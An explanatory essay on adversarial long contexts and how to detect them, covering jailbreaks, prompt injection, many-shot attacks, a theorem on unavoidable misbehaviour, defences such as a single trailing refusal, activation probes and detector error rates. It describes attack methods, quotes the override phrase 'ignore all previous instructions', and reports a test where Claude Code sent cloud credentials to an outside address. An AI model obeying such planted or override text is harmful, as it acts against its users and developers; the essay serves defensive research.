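# Detecting adversarial long contexts and the language models they have changed

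## How a context changes a model, and what detection means

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, continues the text it is given, so someone who controls part of that text can push the model to break its developer's or user's rules. Text placed there for this purpose is called an adversarial context. Developers train models to resist such text, which helps, but no method so far stops every attempt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this limitation as the reason for working on monitors, which are systems that check a model while people use it. A monitor can inspect the input for attempts to steer the model toward harm, or inspect the running model for signs that its behaviour has already changed.

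### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. *The Context Window*, a newsletter essay, gives the rule of thumb that an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. A 1,000-word email is roughly 1,300 tokens, and a 300-page book is roughly 100,000.

The context window is all the text a model can process at once. It includes the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, any attached documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the model's own replies. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, distinct from the much larger body of text used in training. A chat model has access to earlier messages only by processing the whole exchange again for each reply. A sentence planted in the second message is therefore still part of the input at the fiftieth, unless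 the software around the model has trimmed or summarised the history.

### What changes and what stays the same

Training fixes a model's weights, the stored numbers that Fortune (2025) calls its "internal settings". Every user of a given version gets the same weights. The model uses these weights to compute activations, which are internal numbers for each token it reads or writes. Activations depend on the surrounding text, so they differ from one conversation to the next.

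Even a harmless prompt can change how a model behaves without changing its weights. Suppose ten lines of a prompt each give a Chinese word and its English equivalent, and an eleventh gives only a Chinese word. A capable model fills in the English, though nobody asked for a translation. It has picked up the pattern from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given the same Chinese word at the start of a fresh conversation, the model may instead offer a definition or ask what the user wants. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge the model already gained in training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, add that it can work for patterns that never appeared in training.

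Nobody has a full account of the mechanism, but Dherin and colleagues offer part of one. A typical language model stacks many blocks. Each block has an attention layer, through which the computation for one token draws on the tokens before it, and a small network that transforms the result. They show that running a block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context and with slightly different weights in the small network. For a single weight matrix the idea fits on one line. Let $a$ be the attention output for a token on its own, $d$ the shift that the context adds to it, and $W$ the matrix that comes next. Then

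$$W(a + d) = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W d\, a^{\top}}{a^{\top} a}.$$

The stored $W$ never changes. $\Delta W$ describes the context's effect, differs for each token, and disappears when the context is removed. Still, the equivalence makes it less surprising that a long prompt can affect a model somewhat like a little extra training.

An affected model is a running copy that behaves differently from normal because of what it has read. The stored weights don't change, so other copies running on the same weights are unaffected, and examining the weights would not reveal the problem. Any evidence has to come from the text that copy has read, its activations or its behaviour.

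Some attacks also rely on in-context learning. The many-shot attack is a prompt that contains many invented examples of a model complying with harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), it relies on the same ability that lets a model complete the translation list. A developer cannot simply remove that ability, because users want it.

### Who writes the hostile text

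A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Kumari's *AI jailbreak* describes users who ask the model to play a character with no restrictions, or who begin with innocent questions and move toward the forbidden one over several exchanges. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user or developer puts hostile instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection vs jailbreak*, by the software company Archestra, distinguishes the two by the user's role, which is attacker in a jailbreak and victim in a prompt injection. As it points out, suspending the user's account works against a jailbreaker, but it does nothing to a stranger who left instructions on a web page.

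Sources disagree about whether "prompt injection" includes jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, complained that people kept using it for jailbreaks. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definition, which requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. OWASP, a body that publishes software security standards, instead treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. ARMO, a security vendor, finds that grouping reasonable for a simple chatbot, where both arrive through the same input box, but also observes that Willison's distinction can't be seen in the text itself. "Ignore your earlier instructions" may be the same string of tokens whether a user typed it or a web page contained it, so a detector can tell the two cases apart only if the surrounding software tracks where each passage came from.

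Models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some figures from a tracker that the testing company Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even a 2.3% rate would be a concern for a company whose agents open thousands of unfamiliar documents a day.

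For jailbreaks, the length of the conversation can matter as much as the model. Cisco's researchers tested 15 closed models from five companies with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over more than 1,400 conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed against about 18% of the single prompts and 73% of the longer attacks. Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate of all the models in conversation, about 8%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a longer context, because an attacker in a conversation can also adjust after each refusal. But it does mean that, for many attacks, a detector needs to judge the conversation as a whole rather than each message separately.

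The models in that test are no longer the newest. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". OpenAI bases this claim on its own offline tests and its internal and external jailbreak testing programme.

### Why the size of the window matters

GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens in 2020, enough for a few pages. By November 2026, windows of about a million tokens were common among leading models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists one million for Claude Fable 5.2 and all four Gemini 4 models, and 1.05 million for GPT-6.2. 0G Labs says its model 0GM-2.0 can draw on 120 million tokens of built-in memory (Riley, 2026, *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*). In that design, the model determines when to look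 back for earlier material. If such designs spread, a hostile passage could stay in memory for weeks before it had any effect.

The extra room lets a lawyer load a whole case file, and lets an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools) keep the history of a day's work. But each added document or tool result is another place where a stranger's text can enter, and a user with a million tokens to fill can build attacks that would never have fitted into 2,048. *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024), the paper behind Anthropic's announcement, therefore calls long contexts "a rich new attack surface". Failures are also more serious with agents. Kumari notes that when an attack succeeds, a chatbot produces a bad answer, while an agent with access to customer records or company software may act on the attacker's behalf.

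Hostile text is also harder to find in a longer context. A hostile paragraph of 100 words takes about 130 tokens, roughly one part in 7,700 of a full million-token window, and the rest may be harmless. Having a second language model read the whole window is an imperfect remedy, because accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, as Anthropic acknowledges in the documentation for its own models.

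### Two questions for a detector

The questions "Is this input an attempt to steer the model?" and "Has this model been steered?" can have different answers. Suppose a shopping assistant reads web pages for its user and has the user's card details.

| | The model behaves normally | The model's behaviour has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is trying to steer it toward harm | Failed attempt: a product page contains hidden instructions to send the card number to an outside address. The assistant reports the price and sends nothing. | Successful attack: the assistant reads the same page and sends the card number. |
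| Nobody is trying to steer it toward harm | Harmless conversation: the user asks which of two washing machines is quieter, and the assistant compares them. | Drift without an attacker: the user and the assistant write a comic story for hours about a reckless salesman. Later the user asks a serious question about a loan, and the assistant answers as the salesman would. |

A perfect detector for the first question would raise an alarm in both cells of the top row, and a perfect detector for the second would raise one in both cells of the right-hand column. A successful attack would trigger both detectors, so the defender has two chances to catch it. A failed attack leaves the model unchanged, but the operator still wants to know about it because the same page may work on the next model that reads it. The reckless salesman example contains no hostile text, so even a perfect detector of attacks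 in the input would not flag it.

An input check can also finish earlier, before the model has written anything. Evidence that a model has changed exists only after the model has read the text, and sometimes only after it has begun to act.

A detector can look inside the model without answering the second question. Kramár and colleagues train their detectors on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Such a detector should flag a request even when Gemini would have refused it.

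### The vocabulary of detection

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here usually "harmful" and "harmless". Developers make one by training a model on labeled examples or by giving a general language model written instructions for judging text. Fortune compares classifiers to extra security gates that stop unsafe prompts before they reach the main model, though many also run while the main model is working.

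Most classifiers first produce a score, a number that rises as a case looks more like the harmful examples. Scores often run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of harm only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes, on text similar to what the classifier will process in use.

The threshold is the score above which the system acts, for instance by blocking the request or sending it for closer inspection. Setting it means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted most. In 2026, Anthropic instead accepted more false alarms from the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 so that they would miss fewer dangerous requests. It did this by widening what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably innocent requests that the classifiers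 block anyway.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. If it flags 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, the rate is 2%. The rate depends on which harmless prompts are in the test, because a detector that doesn't flag recipes may still flag a security engineer's daily work. Kramár and colleagues therefore measure it separately on four kinds of harmless data, including conversations that resemble attacks and long stretches of random traffic.

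The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector misses, so 15 misses in 100 attacks is a rate of 15%. Lowering the threshold might cut the misses to 5 and raise the false alarms from 20 to 50 without improving the detector. The false negative and false alarm rates therefore mean little without each other. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Either a better classifier or a more permissive threshold could explain the drop, and the share of attacks missed before and after would help to distinguish the two.

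The base rate is the share of harmful cases among everything the detector checks. Test sets often contain similar numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, but attacks may be rare in a public service. When they are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most alarms false.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, researchers run labelled prompts through the model, record its activations, usually at a single middle layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from them. Probes are attractive because they are cheap to run. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic, whereas having a second language model of comparable ability read every conversation could double the bill. Google has put such probes into public versions of Gemini to catch cyber misuse. In August 2026, OpenAI described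 a related arrangement for its own agents, in which detectors of internal activity run at every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

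## What it means that a model cannot resist an attack

Saying that a language model "cannot resist" an attack may mean that the model fails on some share of attempts, that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, or that there exists some prompt that must make it fail. Tests can measure how often a model fails and how long it withstands repeated attacks. The third claim rests on a mathematical argument, so its strength depends on whether the argument's premises hold for real models.

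### From one attempt to a hundred

A model that stops most single attacks can still fail against most attackers who keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan in which a single strong prompt injection succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. Attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63% of the time with 100.

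If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p$ at 4.7%, this would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate after 100 attempts is much lower, at 63%, probably because some targets fail within a few attempts while others withstand almost all of them. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that jailbreak success over repeated attempts doesn't follow a clean power law. Nobody can therefore reliably calculate the hundred-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate, and developers don't always publish both. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave prompt injection scores but did not show how they change over repeated attempts.

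Another prompt could still defeat a model that resists every prompt in such a test, because the test covers only the prompts that someone tried.

### The argument that some prompt must succeed

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a prompt exists for any model that meets certain conditions. The paper scores every sentence for a behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write.

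They then take the model's output distribution, meaning the probability it gives to every possible text, and write it as a mixture of two components:

$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}.$$

$P_{-}$ produces badly behaved text and $P_{+}$ produces well-behaved text. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of $P_{-}$ in the mixture before the model has read anything. Safety training may make $\alpha$ tiny, but the theorem only requires it to be above zero.

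Reading a prompt $s$ changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}.$$

A page of insults is far more likely to come from a component that produces insults than from one that doesn't, so a model with such a page in its context gives that component more weight when it continues the text.

For the bad component to win, the evidence has to keep accumulating. Wolf and colleagues therefore require the two components to be distinguishable. On text drawn from the bad component, each further sentence must favour that component by a log ratio that averages more than some fixed $\beta$, however many sentences came before. They also require the bad component to stay bad after every possible prompt, with an average score at or below some negative value. Under these conditions a prompt of

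$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score to within $\epsilon$ of that negative value, or below it.

This length stays short because it depends on $\alpha$ only through a logarithm. With $\beta = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\log(1/\alpha) = 25$, the formula gives 2.9, so three sentences are enough even though the bad component's initial weight is about one in 70 billion. If further training made $\alpha$ a million times smaller without changing $\beta$, the attacker would need about 1.4 more sentences. The values of $\log(1/\alpha)$ and $\beta$ used here are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for models in Meta's Llama family, which were 18 to 30 and 5 to 20 respectively.

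The result extends to some common defences. If the developer puts a block of well-behaved text ahead of the user's prompt, the attack length that guarantees success grows in proportion to the length of that block. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the context and count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. Generating $n$ replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the required length, or 0.7 of a sentence for a thousand replies when $\beta$ is 10.

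### How well the premises fit real models

The mixture premise is easy to grant because any probability distribution can be split into two parts. Wolf and colleagues suggest thinking of the components as different sources of training text, some toxic and some polite. But the theorem also requires a component that keeps behaving badly whatever it reads, and a model that produces one bad sentence in a trillion by accident may not contain one. The abstract omits this requirement and claims the result for any behaviour with a finite probability.

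A developer could try to break the distinguishability condition by training on many transcripts in which a user writes a long hostile prompt and the assistant declines. The good component would then predict hostile prompts about as well as the bad component does, so a hostile prompt would hardly shift the odds between the two. The proof does not rule this out.

Wolf and colleagues show that the condition can also hold in a weaker form, in which the gap between the components shrinks toward zero as a power of the prompt's length. If the evidence from the $n$th sentence falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, for example, the total still grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ and eventually exceeds any starting disadvantage. The required prompt is longer, though, and may not fit in the context window. Wolf and colleagues note that limits on prompt length could, in theory, act as a guardrail for a well-aligned model.

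Their experiments showed that a short prompt can be enough to make a model behave badly. Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. They then gave the ordinary chat model text sampled from the stand-in. The difference between the two models' outputs shrank to near zero over about three sentences, and the chat model's behaviour turned bad at a similar length. An aligning prompt at the start delayed this by about one sentence. A version of Llama 2 without safety training had a $\beta$ about five times smaller than the chat model's. This led them to conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though they left the question open.

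The theorem thus describes something that happened to Llama 2, at least for the two behaviours Wolf and colleagues tested, disagreeableness and opposition to immigration. A single sentence can express either attitude. The proof covers only the next sentence, as they acknowledge, and a reply that opens badly is still far from working instructions for a weapon. Their stand-in also came from fine-tuning the target model itself, which an outsider usually can't do with a closed model. Finally, the theorem is about a model with fixed weights that reads whatever it receives. It doesn't cover software that withholds the prompt or stops the reply, though such filters have limits of their own.

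### The many-shot experiments of 2024

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic provided the best-known measurements of how an attack strengthens with length. They had a language model write the invented exchanges for their many-shot prompts, put up to 256 of these before a final harmful request, and recorded whether the model under test complied. On Claude 2.0, five exchanges had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. On yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 exchanges were enough for the attack to work on all five models in the study (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B). The rate of harmful replies to the most serious requests had not levelled off even with the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

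The team also measured the probability that a model assigned to a harmful reply, which reveals a trend even while such replies are too rare to turn up in a sample. With $n$ examples in the prompt, they found

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply})\right] = C\,n^{-s} + K.$$

The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. $C$ sets its starting height, $s$ sets how quickly examples lower it, and $K$ is a floor. When $K$ is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where $C$ determines the intercept and $s$ the slope. In-context learning on harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, as one would expect if the attack relies on the same ability.

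Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but hardly changed the slope. The researchers then trained models specifically on many-shot prompts of up to ten examples, either by showing them harmless replies or by penalising harmful ones, and the slope again hardly changed. Anthropic wrote that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

The delay can still be useful. If $s$ were 0.5 and training doubled $C$, an attacker would need four times as many examples to reach the same probability. But the researchers found that adding another known jailbreak could lower the intercept again. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also had steeper slopes, so the same number of extra examples affected them more.

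These results are evidence against the idea that training can break Wolf and colleagues' distinguishability condition. Training on examples of hostile prompts followed by harmless replies should have flattened the curve, but it didn't. However, the test was narrow. Training used at most ten examples per prompt, the evaluation of the supervised version used up to 30, and the models are now old. The researchers left open whether a different training method could reduce $s$ or raise $K$.

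*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in a newer open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that an attack's success depends mainly on context length, and less on the attack's content.

In a much-quoted result, the 2024 study also found that one defence cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% on requests involving deception, with 205 examples in the prompt. According to the full paper, the 2% comes from modifying the prompt alone, by placing written warnings about jailbreaking before and after it. Anthropic's announcement describes the defence as "classification and modification of the prompt", which makes it sound as if a classifier caught the attacks. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt instead lowered the success rate only to 54%. The researchers hadn't yet measured how much the warnings would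 harm ordinary use.

### Why a better start only moves the tipping point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula that helps to explain why training delays a many-shot attack without stopping it. They treat each example in the prompt as evidence about which pattern the model should continue, such as the answers of a psychopathic character. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the pattern and $N$ is the number of examples, their formula is

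$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{r} + a m.$$

The left side is the log-odds of a fitting answer. The starting value $b$ is strongly negative for a character that safety training has suppressed. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence, and the exponent $r$ is below 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones. The last term describes activation steering, in which a researcher adds a chosen vector to the model's activations with strength $m$. An attacker who can only write text cannot do this, so $m$ is zero here.

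The general form comes from Bayes' rule, in which the new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the evidence. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in direct proportion to $N$. Bigelow and colleagues added the exponent as a discount to match the power laws that earlier researchers had observed, and they fit its size to data.

Suppose the log-odds start at −8, $\gamma$ is 1, and evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples. With 36 examples the log-odds are −8 + 6 = −2, or a probability of 12%. The table compares this model with one that starts at −12.

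| Examples in the prompt | Chance of a fitting answer, start at −8 | Chance of a fitting answer, start at −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.0006% |
| 36 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 88% | 12% |
| 144 | 98% | 50% |
| 196 | 99.8% | 88% |

Without any examples in the prompt, the better-trained model gives the bad answer about 55 times less often, roughly once in 163,000 replies instead of once in 3,000. A developer who tested only short prompts would see a huge improvement. But the number of examples needed to get the bad answer half the time rises only from 64 to 144, so the improvement almost disappears when an attacker can fit 200 examples in the prompt.

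A million-token window makes this worse because it holds about 3,700 examples, if 256 take 70,000 tokens. To keep the 50% point outside the window under the same assumptions, training would have to push the starting log-odds below about −61, or odds of roughly one in $10^{26}$. Reducing $\gamma$ or $r$, so that each example carries less evidence, would be far more effective, but training in Anthropic's experiments failed to do roughly that.

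Bigelow and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 examples, using yes/no questions about five character types, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Two other models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, gave similar results. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. But the held-out cases differed in steering strength, so this is weak evidence that the curve continues to thousands of examples. The formula was also fitted to averages over many prompts, and an individual prompt may change the model's behavior after fewer or more examples than the formula predicts. Agreeing with a psychopathic statement, as in these tests, is also much easier than giving competent help with a crime.

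The formula also depends only on the number of examples, not their order. Recent work on defences suggests that order matters a great deal.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

The defence SafeEnd adds one invented exchange after the user's request, in which someone asks how to get around security checks and the assistant refuses. The exchange is the same for every prompt, and the model's weights don't change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SafeEnd in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, using four models and requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The success rate of many-shot attacks fell from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was only about 10% without the defence and fell to between 4% and 5% with it.

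The effect depended mostly on the exchange's position. On the Llama model, the same exchange cut the attack's success rate only to 58.0% when Chen and colleagues placed it at the start of the context, and to 42.5% when they placed it in the middle. This fits Anthropic's 2024 results, in which refusals at the start did little but warnings on both sides of the prompt worked well.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest Bayesian account, in which one refusal should hardly matter against dozens of examples of compliance. Even if a final refusal carries unusual weight, it supplies a fixed amount of evidence, so a long enough attack should still outweigh it. But in Chen and colleagues' longer test, many-shot success stayed at about 4% or less on all four models, from 32 examples up to 256. They argue that safety training maps a wide range of harmful requests onto one narrow set of refusals,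 so a single refusal pulls the model's activations back strongly. Their supporting derivation, which treats in-context learning as approximate fine-tuning, is suggestive but depends on simplifying assumptions.

SafeEnd's side effects look small. It added about 0.05 seconds to a reply on the Llama model, and in most cases it lowered scores on ordinary tasks by a few tenths of a point. The Llama model wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts in one test set, up from 9.0%. On another set, the Qwen model's rate of wrong refusals doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

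One reason to wait for a replication is that Chen and colleagues report inconsistent figures. Their main results give the unprotected Qwen model's failure rate with 32 examples as 39.5%, but elsewhere they report 22.0% at 32 examples, rising steadily to 39.5% at 256. Success rates for two conversational attacks also fell to exactly 0.0% on all four models, but the automated classifier that judged the replies could have counted some as safe because the model had lost track of the original request. Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed, which makes that explanation less likely. Most importantly, the study did not test attacks designed to defeat SafeEnd. SafeEnd's added text is fixed and published, so an attacker can prepare for it.

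*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) supports the broader idea. It describes a system that looks up safety examples resembling the incoming attack and adds them to the context. A small number of these examples significantly reduced attack success.

### How well recent models resist

Many-shot attacks work less well on newer models than they did on Claude 2.0. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested o1-mini and o1-preview, two early OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. The attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on one set of misuse requests and up to 25% on another. Without SafeEnd, Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 examples. Both rates still rose as the prompts grew longer.

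The most detailed figures for 2026 models concern prompt injection. In a May 2026 engineering post on how it contains Claude, Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark for agents. An attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded about 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 63% that The Decoder reported for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts. Both figures come from Gray Swan, but the sets of attacks may differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

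*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a chart from July that allows a fairer comparison, because all the models were tested on the same benchmark.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
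| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With one attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Rates this low suggest that models can resist most such attacks. Training and model design clearly matter, since the best model in the chart is ten times as hard to break as GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to Anthropic's engineering post, training, system prompts and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do without limiting what it could do.

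A low injection rate also doesn't protect a model whose legitimate user has been fooled. InfoQ (2026) describes a controlled exercise in which a phishing message led an employee to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the person the agent was supposed to obey, so the text contained little for it to resist.

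Safeguards around a model can stop some of the attacks that the model itself fails to resist. Anthropic tested Claude models that operate a web browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment, and measured the share of individual attacks that succeeded. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with an older set, and 1.4% with an improved set. Sonnet 4.5 was less resistant, with 13.8% succeeding without safeguards, but the improved set reduced this to 1.9%, lower than the rate for Opus 4.5 without safeguards.

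## What counts as an adversarial context and what counts as an affected model

Training or testing a detector requires examples labelled "attack" or "harmless", and those labels depend on how an adversarial context is defined. It could be a text that has harmful content, has the structure of an attack, was written to steer the model, or actually changes the model. Even ordinary documents can get different labels under these definitions.

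Suppose a safety paper quotes jailbreak prompts to study them, a novel describes several murders at length, and a long coding session changes a model's behavior although nobody attacked it. Suppose also that a supplier fills its product pages with thousands of friendly words about purchasing assistants that chose it without comparing prices, hoping a customer's AI agent will do the same. The supplier's text contains no orders or forbidden words.

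| An adversarial context has... | Safety paper | Violent novel | Coding session | Supplier's pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Adversarial | Adversarial, if violence counts as harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| The structure of an attack | Adversarial | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| An author who means to steer the model | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Adversarial |
| An effect on the model | Adversarial only if the model obeys a quoted prompt | Adversarial only if the model's behaviour changes | Adversarial | Adversarial only if the agent favours the supplier |

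### Judging a text by its content or structure

Most rules about harmful content exist to protect readers. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) uses a rule that labels a text unsafe if violence or other sensitive material is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, and safe if the material is mild or incidental. This rule would label many war novels unsafe. Language models can be more lenient. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) finds that they treat the violence in classics such as *War and Peace* as historically instructive. An advertiser or a school library might need either judgement, but neither predicts whether a novel will make a model help with a crime.

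Attacks can also have harmless wording. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published prompt injection detectors on emails and tables that ended with a planted instruction. Some instructions inserted scams or misinformation, while others made the model do something its user hadn't asked for, such as replying in emoji or in a cipher. All three detectors classified the second kind as safe with near-certainty. When Biswas varied the wording and placement of the instructions separately, the detectors responded to harmful wording, not to the presence of an instruction inside a document. A reply in emoji does little damage, but a more damaging instruction, such as one to forward an invoice, can be worded just as mildly.

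A structural definition, which covers any instruction placed where only data belongs, would include the emoji order, but harmless text often has the same form. The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) flagged prompts that opened with "ignore all previous instructions" even when the request that followed was benign. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that standard activation probes on six open models flagged 92–98% of harmless passages formatted like an injection. Adding such passages to the training data cut the rate to 3–16% in applications that the probes had seen during training.

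The safety paper is difficult because it both contains harmful wording and has the form of an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) sorted a detector's false alarms on harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. Discussion of security or platforms made up 26% of the false alarms, and creative writing or role play another 16%. Training on more harmless examples may not prevent false alarms on text from new sources. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), hand-picked harmless examples removed false alarms on similar text but left most of those on security-related prompts from public collections. Deleting the quoted attacks doesn't help someone who wants a summary of the paper. According to *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), a model should not obey such text, but it should not suppress it when the task requires it as data.

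### Long contexts full of harmless text

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tested how much the content of a long attack matters. Each prompt had an opening instruction, a body of up to 128,000 tokens and one of 50 clearly harmful questions. The body normally held invented exchanges, as in other many-shot attacks. The researchers varied the number, topic and harmfulness of these exchanges, repeated a single exchange hundreds of times, or replaced the exchanges with essays or lorem ipsum (meaningless placeholder text). They ran the main tests on six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to judge the replies.

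Length mattered more than the number of examples. On Llama-3.1-70B, the attack succeeded 88% of the time when 128 long examples filled the 128,000 tokens, 85% with 512 shorter ones, and 80% with 2,048 very short ones. With 256 of the 512 examples, which halved the length, the attack succeeded 4% of the time. The topic of the examples made no consistent difference.

Harmless text often worked as well as harmful text. On the same model, the attack succeeded 95% of the time when lorem ipsum filled the context window. With essays, the success rate peaked at 91% at about 8,000 tokens and fell to 15% at full length.

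These results are a problem for defining adversarial contexts by content, because the filler helped the attack and no content rule would flag it. But they don't show that filler alone makes a model misbehave. The prompts in the filler tests still began with an instruction telling the model its restrictions no longer applied, and ended with a harmful question. A content check could flag the prompt if it found those few lines, but filler makes them harder to find. In *LongGuard* (2026), the share of unsafe texts that safety classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25% as harmless filler lengthened the input from about 250 tokens to 32,000.

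Context length clearly affects some models a great deal, but a longer context isn't always more dangerous, so Kim and colleagues' claim that length is the primary factor seems too strong. With Llama-3.1-70B, placing one harmless exchange of about 250 tokens between the instruction and the question raised the attack's success rate from 3% to 83%. As the researchers added more harmless exchanges, the rate fell to zero and then rose to 33% at full length. Full-length prompts of 512 harmful examples never worked on Llama-3.1-8B and worked only 4% of the time on Qwen2.5-72B.

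In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) found similar inconsistency when they padded AI agents' instructions. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused about 40% of harmful tasks, up from about 5%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80%, though the paper gives the final figure as 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Grok 4 Fast's scores on harmless tasks also fell to zero at this length, so its lower refusal rate didn't mean it completed more harmful tasks.

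### Judging by the author's intent or the text's effect

Lorem ipsum becomes part of an attack when somebody puts it in the context to make the model break its rules. It therefore works best to define an adversarial context by its author's purpose. This definition sensibly excludes three of the four cases above (the safety paper, the novel and the coding session) and includes the supplier's pages.

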